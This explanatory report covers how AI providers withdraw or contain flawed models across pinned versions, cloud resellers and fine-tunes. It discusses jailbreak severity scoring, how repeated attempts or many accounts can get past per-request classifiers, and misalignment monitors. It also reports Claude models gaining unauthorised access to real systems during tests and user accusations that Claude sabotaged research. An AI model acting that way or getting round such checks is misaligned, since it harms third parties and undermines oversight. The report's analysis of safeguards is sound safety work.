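# Withdrawing a flawed AI model from pinned versions, cloud resellers and customer fine-tunes

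## What it means to withdraw a model that others rely on

A company withdraws an AI model when it stops people from using a model it has already released. Companies do this routinely, mostly because newer models need the computing capacity that older ones take up. Less often, they do it because someone has found a serious flaw, such as a reliable way around the model's safety training. By then other businesses have usually built the model into their own software, cloud companies may be reselling it, and some customers may have trained their own versions of it. Switching the model off disrupts all of them, and in some places the company that made the model cannot switch it off itself.

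A language model consists mainly of its weights, the many numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The provider, the company that develops a model and decides on its release (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), normally keeps the weights on servers and doesn't give them to customers. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to an application programming interface (API), a fixed address and format through which one program can call another. The servers run the request through the weights and send back an answer. This is called serving a model.

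Each request must name the model that should answer it, and the customer's programmers write that name into their code, as in `model="gpt-5.5"` in the samples in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide. The name tends to stay where they first put it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,931 code changes that open-source developers made to replace retired models. In 94% of them, the developers had to edit the program itself because the name was there rather than in a settings file.

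A developer can fully withdraw a model only if people use it through a hosted service. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers administrators several ways to restrict DeepSeek models, but warns that these restrictions do not cover copies that customers import themselves or run directly on rented machines. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a warning or a corrected version and hope that people notice.

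### Snapshots, aliases and fine-tuned models

Providers revise their models often. A snapshot is a fixed version that a customer can request by name, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025. An alias, such as OpenAI's `chat-latest`, is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. Pinning means requesting a particular snapshot so that the model's behaviour stays the same.

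A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic used to put a date in every snapshot name and offered undated aliases alongside. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, an undated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself the snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such names lead to the latest version. Anyone who calls a recent Claude model by its name has therefore pinned it, intentionally or not.

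Customers can also have the provider's model trained further on their own examples, such as a few thousand letters in an insurance company's house style. The resulting fine-tuned model remains tied to the base model it was made from. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it shuts down the fine-tuned versions on the same schedule.

### One request from a bank, and who can stop it

Suppose a bank uses Claude to summarise customer complaints and buys access through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service. AWS is then a reseller, a cloud or data company that offers another company's model to its own customers. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, the request takes roughly this path.

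1. The bank's program composes the request. Two of its settings matter here, an AWS region such as `us-east-1` and a model name such as `anthropic.claude-opus-5-5`. The bank's programmers can stop the request by changing the name or turning the feature off.
2. The program attaches credentials. A cloud administrator at the bank has written a policy listing the models that these credentials may call, and can strike a model off the list without touching the program.
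3. The request arrives at AWS, which checks the credentials and the bank's usage limits. AWS also decides, model by model, which customers get access, so it can turn away one customer or all of them.
4. AWS's servers run the weights and return an answer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the models sit in a separate account for each provider, inside AWS, which the provider cannot enter. AWS can take the model off these servers.

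Anthropic made the model and may be the first to learn that something is wrong with it, but its staff have no access to the machines that run it, and AWS does not pass them the bank's requests or the model's answers. To stop the bank from using the model, Anthropic has to get AWS or the bank to act.

Bedrock is a partner-operated platform, which means the reseller runs the model and sets the retirement dates. On a provider-operated platform, the provider does both, even when a cloud company makes the sale. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service of this kind, which the bank could have used to buy Claude without leaving AWS. The bank would log in with its AWS credentials and pay through AWS, but Anthropic would run the model and could cut the request off itself.

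A customer therefore can't reliably tell from its invoice who controls the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's model marketplace, among the platforms that Anthropic operates, while Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Anthropic directs firms to Bedrock if they are in regulated industries and need AWS to be the only company processing their data, or if they need certain US government security clearances. As a result, many of the most cautious customers are probably on the platforms where the provider has the least direct control.

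### Four acts that people confuse

"Rolling back" a model can mean at least four things, and two of them leave the flawed weights running. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early incident-response framework for advanced AI models, already discussed emergency shutdown separately from the general range of corrections.

The mildest step is to change which model an alias points to. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists moves of `chat-latest` to a newer snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, as it told developers in October 2025, but it no longer issues aliases for new models, so this step isn't available for them. Customers who use an alias get the new model automatically, while those who pinned the old snapshot keep using the old weights. A provider could therefore truthfully announce that it had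 switched to a corrected version while a large part of its business customers still used the flawed one.

A provider can also add a safeguard around a model without changing its name or weights. This is often a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Claude Fable 5 has extra classifiers of this sort on Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft explains that when they block something, the customer's program receives a technically successful response with the label "refusal" in place of an answer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs of misalignment while the model works through a task and can stop the conversation for review.

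Safeguards can reach customers who have pinned a snapshot, because pinning does not fix every part of the system. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a name will not change, but says that the classifiers, request routing and sampling logic (the step that picks each next piece of text) can. OpenAI made a similar change on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images but kept both names. It advised customers who send images to run their tests again.

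In a planned retirement, the provider stops serving the model's weights on a date it announces in advance. This announcement is called deprecation. Existing customers can keep using the model until the retirement date, after which their requests fail. On the Claude API, those requests return a 404 error, the same code that a web browser shows for a missing page. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and set its retirement for 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so a retirement notice alone doesn't indicate that a model is flawed.

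Emergency withdrawal removes a model without the usual notice period, for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI promises minimum notice periods except where safety or compliance concerns call for faster withdrawal. In the clearest case so far, Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Both are available again.

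### Why customers pin

OpenAI strongly recommends that customers pin production applications to specific model snapshots, because even snapshots from the same model family can give different results. Small differences can do damage, even when the new results are no worse.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems and asked for only the code. They submitted the answers unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, which accepted 52% of the March snapshot's answers and 10% of the June snapshot's. The June snapshot had started to add formatting that makes chat windows display text as code, with three backticks and the word "python" on the line before the code and three more backticks after it. This formatting helps human readers, but it isn't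 valid Python, so a program that runs the answer unedited stops at the first line. Once the researchers removed the formatting, 70% of the June answers passed. The newer snapshot therefore wrote more correct code, but would still have broken a product built on the older one.

Better models have not quite ended such trouble in the three years since. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields to the edit command of a coding tool called Pi, which the older Claude models did not do. The edits were correct in the cases Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejects any command that departs from its expected structure. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. A fresh one-line request did not reproduce the fault, and a strict mode that holds the model to the declared structure eliminated it. This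 evidence comes from one tool and a few transcripts, so it can't show how common such faults are, but it does show how easily a customer's quick trial of a new model could miss one.

Businesses that have changed models report similar problems. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe a search product from their company, Tursio, that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The company wrote the product's prompts for GPT-4-32k, and they passed every test on that model. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, where some of the failures were answers in a format that the product's software could not read. Even a failure rate of 2% or 3% can matter, because each question to the product triggers an average of 33 model calls, and a bad answer to any of them could spoil the result. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed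 every test.

Rewriting prompts does not always make a replacement model usable. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service product from the software company Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The product needs every answer in a fixed XML layout, with a flag for questions that the model cannot answer. They dropped two OpenAI models because neither could follow the layout consistently. A third model, Qwen3-32B, had similar trouble until they added examples of correct output to the prompt.

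Pinning is therefore sensible engineering. But a customer who pins to avoid surprises also keeps any flaw in the pinned snapshot, even after the provider releases a corrected one.

### Where the time goes

A provider that has a model's weights on its own servers can stop serving them immediately, so any delay in withdrawing the model must have another cause. This delay is measured by the effective rollback time, which is the time from the decision to withdraw a model until a stated share of its use, such as 95%, has stopped.

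On partner-operated platforms, the provider depends on another company, which runs the servers and sets its own schedule. Elsewhere, the provider can act itself but may still have reasons to wait. It has usually promised customers notice, at least six months for most OpenAI models and at least 60 days for Anthropic's public ones, and they have planned around it. Customers with fine-tuned models lose those along with the base model and have to start again from a different one. Some customers also cannot accept a replacement until their own reviewers have approved it. Casey and colleagues, for example, could consider only models that had already passed Verint's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in every region where its customers' data is stored.

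## Adding safeguards instead of withdrawing, and which copies they reach

A provider that learns of a flaw in a model can add a filter, repair the model or withdraw it. A filter, such as a safety classifier, leaves the weights unchanged. Repairing the model means training the flaw out, which produces new weights and, in practice, a new snapshot.

A filter is the obvious first step, since customers keep the snapshot they pinned and nobody has to rewrite a prompt. But it is enough only if software can recognise the flaw in the traffic and the filter sits in front of every copy of the model. How fast the provider must decide depends on how much damage the flaw could do in the meantime, and until the summer of 2026 AI companies had no common way to judge that damage.

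### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed four criteria in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its 30 June announcement that the model would return after the US government's order. They apply to jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) that could help with cyberattacks.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
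- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has reported in confidence gets zero.

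Anthropic published a fuller draft once the model was back. Assessors add up the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when a jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another one or when nobody can patch it soon, but they may not lower it.

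The scale compares a model with whatever else is available, so the same behaviour can become less serious over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have scored high, since no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A filter may therefore only need to work until ordinary tools can do what it blocks.

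The June order shows that a government may act on a finding that would score low on the draft scale. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic ran the same tests on other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Under the scale's rules, this looks like a capability gain of zero or close to it, yet the government had restricted the model within three days of its release. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that ranks this finding low, but the scale's reasoning is sound, because blocking one model achieves little while others give the same help.

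The scale is less useful for choosing between a filter and a withdrawal, because Anthropic does not name a level at which it would take the model offline. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

### The classifier that brought Fable 5 back

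Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding by training a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic announced the fix eighteen days after the government's order. That period included talks with the government and joint testing, so the classifier itself took at most that long.

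When Claude Mythos 5 launched, AWS (2026) described it as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, available to a small group of customers. The capabilities that the classifiers block in Fable 5 are therefore still in the weights. Adding classifiers instead of withdrawing the model lets security teams that Anthropic trusts keep using the full model to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, but it also makes everyone else's safety depend on the classifiers working.

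Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. They are meant to block everything in the first group, which includes writing ransomware. For now, they are also meant to block the second, which covers work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as breaking into a network. The third group contains lower-risk tasks, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of these, but it blocks a large share because it wants a request to look very clearly safe before it gets through. This safety margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The fourth group is ordinary work such as debugging, where any block is a mistake.

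Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, but gave no figure. When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of every million coding requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones.

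Providers can loosen a filter later without releasing a new model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to the safeguards cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Customers who had pinned Fable 5 did not have to change anything.

The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. The real odds are probably much better for the defender, because the block rate is above 99%, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and according to Anthropic the few answers that slip through lack the detail an attacker would need. Still, a filter that judges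 each request separately cannot detect that someone is making repeated attempts.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only behaviour within the safety margin, and Anthropic puts all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 up to the end of June in this category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a provider can respond by training a classifier on that behaviour, as Anthropic did in June. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique, so a classifier for any single behaviour would not block the others. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

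### Flaws that a filter cannot hold

A classifier can look for jailbreaks because someone has to ask the model for something harmful and the model has to supply it. Other flaws are the model's own dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive users or to do deliberately poor work. These can appear when an honest customer makes an ordinary request, and the answer may look just like a good one.

Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to hack and believed, or chose to believe, that their targets were simulated. A filter on requests would have found little to block, because the tests were legitimate and the problem was that the models misjudged their surroundings.

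The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. In them, staff found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took about seven months to notice this incident despite having full records of its own tests, and it has less complete records for much of its customers' traffic.

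Customers can have trouble telling whether a behaviour comes from a filter or from the model. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that in November 2026 some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. The developer Pietro Schirano built an add-on, "DoNotSabotage", that passes such work to other models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time, but that it had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills in training. The complaints do not establish that Claude sabotaged anything. If Anthropic's explanation is right, there is no filter to adjust, and only further training could restore those skills.

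Filters can help against bad dispositions when the misconduct is a recognisable action, such as using a password that nobody gave the model. Software can block such an action whatever the reason for it, and OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra works on this principle. But to catch subtly bad work, a filter would have to distinguish it from good work, which would require it to be about as capable as the model it was checking. For flaws of that kind, the provider has to repair the model and, if the possible harm is serious, withdraw the old weights while it does so.

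### Which copies each measure reaches

Even a good filter protects only the copies whose traffic passes through it. The table shows how far six measures reach, mainly for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, whose terms Anthropic and its resellers have set out in unusual detail. The row on fine-tuned models is based on Amazon's own models, and the last row follows from the definition of an offline machine.

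| Where the model runs | Safety classifier | Changed system prompt | Usage monitoring | Account ban | Rate limit | Retrained weights, same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Yes | Customer must make the change | Yes, by Anthropic | By Anthropic | By Anthropic | No, Anthropic promises fixed weights |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes, on AWS's servers | Customer must make the change | Yes, by AWS | By AWS | By AWS | No, same promise |
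| Microsoft Foundry | Yes, run by Anthropic | Customer must make the change | Yes, by Anthropic | By Anthropic | Unclear | No, same promise |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Customer must make the change | Yes, data stays in Google Cloud | Unclear where Google runs the model | Unclear | No, same promise |
| AWS's US government cloud | Yes | Customer must make the change | Yes | By AWS | By AWS | No, same promise |
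| Fine-tuned model on a cloud company's servers | If the cloud company screens traffic | Customer must make the change | Limited if nobody stores the traffic | By the cloud company | By the cloud company | No, customer must fine-tune again |
| Offline installation | Only the version already installed | Customer must make the change | Only by the customer | No | No | Only if the customer installs them |

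Safety classifiers reach more copies of a model than other safeguards do. Anthropic attaches extra conditions to some models, including Fable 5, because of their capabilities, and its *Covered Models* extends those conditions to every platform that offers the models, including Google Cloud. On Bedrock, classifiers for cybersecurity and biology block far more requests to Fable 5 than to earlier models, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. AWS tells customers to treat a refusal as a normal outcome that their software must handle. It does not charge for a request that the classifier blocks before the model starts to answer, but if the classifier blocks the answer partway through, the customer pays for the part already written.

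An updated classifier may still arrive later on some clouds than on others. Anthropic cannot enter the AWS accounts where Bedrock's models run, so AWS has to install any new version there. When Anthropic announced the June fix, it set the next day as the date for its own services, but for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry it promised to restore access "as quickly as possible".

Whether a new safeguard reaches a fine-tuned model depends largely on whether the company serving the model also screens its traffic. Amazon lets customers build their own versions of its Nova models through a service called Nova Forge and run them on SageMaker, its platform for hosting models. AWS reserves the right to run automatic classifiers on this traffic, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. SageMaker does not store the requests or answers,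 so a filter can catch a harmful request as it arrives, but nobody can search past traffic for patterns. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, so the filter may need to catch more than it would with the base model.

New safeguards can still reach a model that runs on separately rented cloud capacity. Bedrock sells dedicated capacity to customers who commit to a fixed term, though not for Fable 5, and AWS still runs the model. AWS (2026) also offers Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work, and notes that Anthropic's rules on retention, safety review and access apply wherever the model is offered. If a model runs on a machine with no outside connection, the provider cannot update its classifier, read its logs or block its user, so any filter there stays as it was when it was installed.

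A provider can quickly change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, but only in its own apps. Anthropic, for example, writes the system prompts for its Claude apps and can change them for all users at once. Business customers write their own and send them with each request. A provider can recommend a warning or a new instruction, but these customers have to add it themselves, and a customer who wrote the model's name into a program and forgot about it may not.

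Account bans and rate limits restrict customers without changing the model, so they don't help when the model misbehaves for everyone. On Bedrock, AWS controls both. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it can suspend access to one model or the whole service if a customer breaks the rules or does not answer its questions. AWS also considers fraudulent use when setting a customer's quota. A lower limit slows repeated attempts. In the earlier example, an attacker restricted to ten attempts would have about a 10% chance of success, compared with 95% for 300 attempts. Neither measure helps against an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts or uses stolen passwords to get into an honest customer's account.

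Retraining the weights would address the flaw itself, and if a provider could put the new weights behind the existing name, customers who had pinned the model would receive the repair automatically. Anthropic has promised not to change the weights behind a model's name, which rules this out. For example, the limits on research skills that it trained into Fable 5.2 do not affect customers who still use Fable 5.1.

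### Who runs the filters, and who can switch them off

On Microsoft Foundry, two applications built by the same customer can have different companies checking their traffic, depending on which model each uses. Microsoft operates OpenAI's models itself, whereas Anthropic operates Claude, as InfoQ (2026) pointed out in a comparison for European customers. Some Claude models run on Microsoft's machines and the rest on Anthropic's, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates the service in both cases and reviews the content that its safety systems flag.

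Microsoft also runs its own filter alongside the models on Foundry. It designed the filter to detect violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four levels of severity, with optional checks for jailbreaks and copied code. Customers can adjust the filter, and can disable it for individual serverless endpoints, which let them use a model without renting a machine. If a provider relied on this filter to contain a flaw, customers could remove the protection without knowing what it was for.

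Anthropic applies Fable 5's classifiers to all traffic, even from customers it has excused from its data storage rules. The only way it offers to avoid them is access to Mythos 5, which it grants to approved partners.

Some customers have good reasons to want a filter off. AWS warns public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts who have to read threatening messages. A provider that adds a strict filter in an emergency will block some of these people, and they are likely to ask for exemptions. Each exemption leaves another group of users without the filter.

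### Thirty days of stored conversations

Filters that look at one request at a time miss attacks that become visible only across many. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it therefore began requiring every platform to keep the model's prompts and answers for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of what Anthropic hopes to find this way: attackers who send hundreds of variations of one prompt, and large espionage or extortion campaigns. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

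This kind of monitoring has had some success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, from cyberattacks to scams, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The paper cannot show how many operations went unnoticed.

The retention rule conflicted with the zero data retention agreements that many businesses already had, under which a provider or cloud company discards prompts and answers after processing them. Firms that handle medical, legal or financial records often insist on such agreements. The conflict was sharpest on Bedrock, where no model provider had previously seen customers' data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to agree to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic,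 where people might review them, and that Bedrock offered no other setting for the model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft, which sells access to Fable 5, restricted the model's use inside the company because of the rule.

AWS still keeps Fable 5's traffic for up to 30 days, but the data now stays inside AWS, where its own staff carry out any human review. AWS's *Data retention* states that the company does not currently share content with model providers, even for customers who have left the old sharing option on. Customers still have to agree to the review. If an account is set to zero retention, Fable 5 appears as unavailable and requests to it fail, unless the customer has an exemption. Claude Opus 4.8 does not require any retention.

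In September, Anthropic offered a further compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this system, designed with more than 100 customers, a business can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the data. Anthropic is rolling out the system in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026.

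CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. As of November, the 30-day retention rule was still the default on every platform. Only eligible organisations could avoid it, under an arrangement that Anthropic may withdraw. For those organisations, the safeguards are for now mostly classifiers that check each request, although Anthropic says that checking requests separately is not enough to stop the most sophisticated misuse.

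The compromise also changes who is likely to discover the next flaw. A bank that receives a warning about odd behaviour in its own account may assume the problem lies with one employee or program. Anthropic could compare warnings from many customers and recognise a fault in the model, but only if the customers pass them on. On Bedrock, AWS can more easily make that comparison because it holds the traffic of all customers without an exemption.

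## Moving customers off a pinned version

If a filter cannot contain a flaw, the provider has to move customers off the old weights. Planned retirements show how it can do this on its own API. These retirements are deliberately slow so that customers can test a replacement first.

### From announcement to error message

A planned retirement usually goes like this.

1. The provider announces a date. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a public list, and OpenAI also puts the date in a field called `shutdown_date` that a customer's software can look up.
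2. The provider emails customers who still use the model. Anthropic does this only for its own Claude API and tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. The email may also go to a contractor who set up the account. Kim found several developers who learned of a retirement only when their requests failed.
3. The provider names a replacement, which can change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page advised GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November the advice was GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers who had started early had tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended.
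4. Some providers close the model to new customers. Google Cloud does so one month before a Gemini model retires. The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic do not include this step.
5. On the retirement date, the provider stops serving the model and returns errors to requests that still name it. Google now often forwards such requests to a newer model instead.

Customers first have to find out which of their programs use the old model. Anthropic lets them download a spreadsheet of their usage by model and API key (the password a program uses), which can reveal forgotten programs.

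### How much notice providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months' notice for image generators and specialized variants, such as those for coding. It may retire preview models, which it offers for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, usually a year after release.

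Google has loosened its retirement rule for its own Gemini models. As of March 2026, Google Cloud typically set a retirement date when it released a model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to retire exactly one year after its release. By May, Google Cloud was announcing the date only after the next stable version was out, and it had postponed Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement until at least October. The new rule does not guarantee any particular number of days before retirement.

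OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The company does not define these concerns or set a shorter minimum for them. In August, OpenAI's page still included a promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the current version does not.

Neither Anthropic's deprecation page nor Google Cloud's pages on Gemini versions include such an exception. Any right to act faster would have to come from the companies' contracts or from the law. For some Gemini products, such as the coding assistant Gemini Code Assist, Google Cloud refers customers to the "Discontinuation of Services" clause in its terms of service, but that clause covers only the features and services it lists. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within hours in June even though its page has no such exception, so customers should not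 read the 60 days as a guarantee in an emergency.

### How much notice customers get

The table compares these promises with recent retirements. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

| Model | Announced | Last day or switch | Notice | Promised minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days | 60 days |
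| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 60 days |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 days | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | No fixed number |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | No fixed number |
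| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | No fixed number |

Anthropic used to give much more notice of a model's retirement than it promised. It gave 189 days for Claude 3 Opus and 114 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since December 2025, every retirement date it has announced has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, which is about the minimum it promises.

Customers have complained that OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 broke the company's own policy, and the published text supports them. These are general-purpose models with no "preview" in their names, and they do not resemble the chat, coding and research variants that OpenAI lists as specialized. OpenAI's policy page already promised six months' notice in August, and the company gave the full six months for GPT-5.1 two weeks before the GPT-4o notice. The safety and compliance exception could justify a shorter period, but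 OpenAI mentions no such concern about these models.

Notices can also be wrong. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed customers an unusually long list of retirements. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, reproduced the list and includes a correction that one listed model was not retiring. A customer pointed out that the list named the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, which left people who had pinned that snapshot to guess. OpenAI's August list showed a speech model, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, as already shut down in July, but the current list gives it until January 2027. Customers who see dates change like this may reasonably wait before doing any work.

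OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computing power set aside for one customer. It defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the "standard" API. In a routine retirement, dedicated capacity helps customers who cannot move in time. If the model is flawed, the provider also has to end each of these arrangements, and its public list of retired models would not show whether any remain.

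### Most developers move after the shutdown

Longer notice helps only if customers use it. Kim compared the dates of code changes in open-source projects with the official shutdown dates and estimated that developers made 82% of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models and 66% for OpenAI's. Among the late moves, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

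Some late changes were harmless, such as deleting the name of a model that the project no longer used. Two people read a sample of the late moves and classed 40% as repairs to a working product. Some failures may have gone unnoticed for weeks, because about 8% of genuine moves involved software that hid the error, such as an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

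Kim estimates from a statistical model that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late move by about 60%. But the comparison covers only 13 retirements, and some do not fit the pattern. OpenAI gave half a year's notice for `gpt-4-vision-preview`, and 97% of the matched changes still came late. The lowest share of late changes, 13%, followed a full year's notice for OpenAI's Assistants API. Developers had to rewrite code for that move instead of just changing a name, so they had more reason to plan.

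A firm date seems to matter too. In the week after Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers moved away from it steadily, with no rush at either date. Kim could not tell whether Google had shut the model down gradually or the sampled projects depended less on it.

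Customers who move only after requests start to fail do not prolong exposure to the flaw, because nobody is using the flawed weights by then. A customer who takes three months to repair the program just has a longer outage. The notice period does prolong exposure, and most of the developers in this sample did not use it to move.

### Why a careful move takes weeks

Changing the model's name in a program takes a minute, but the new model may reject requests that the old one accepted. Many programs set a "temperature", which controls how much answers vary between attempts. Anthropic's recent models return an error if a program changes this setting from its default. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, programs can no longer write the first words of the model's answer, which was a common way to get a fixed format.

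Even if a request works on the new version, the answers can differ. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test that sent the same prompts to several versions of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. When a prompt lacked information, Claude Haiku 3.5 filled in the data structure, while three newer models returned an empty one, citing security concerns. The test is too small to show how often such differences occur, but any of them could break a program that expects the old output.

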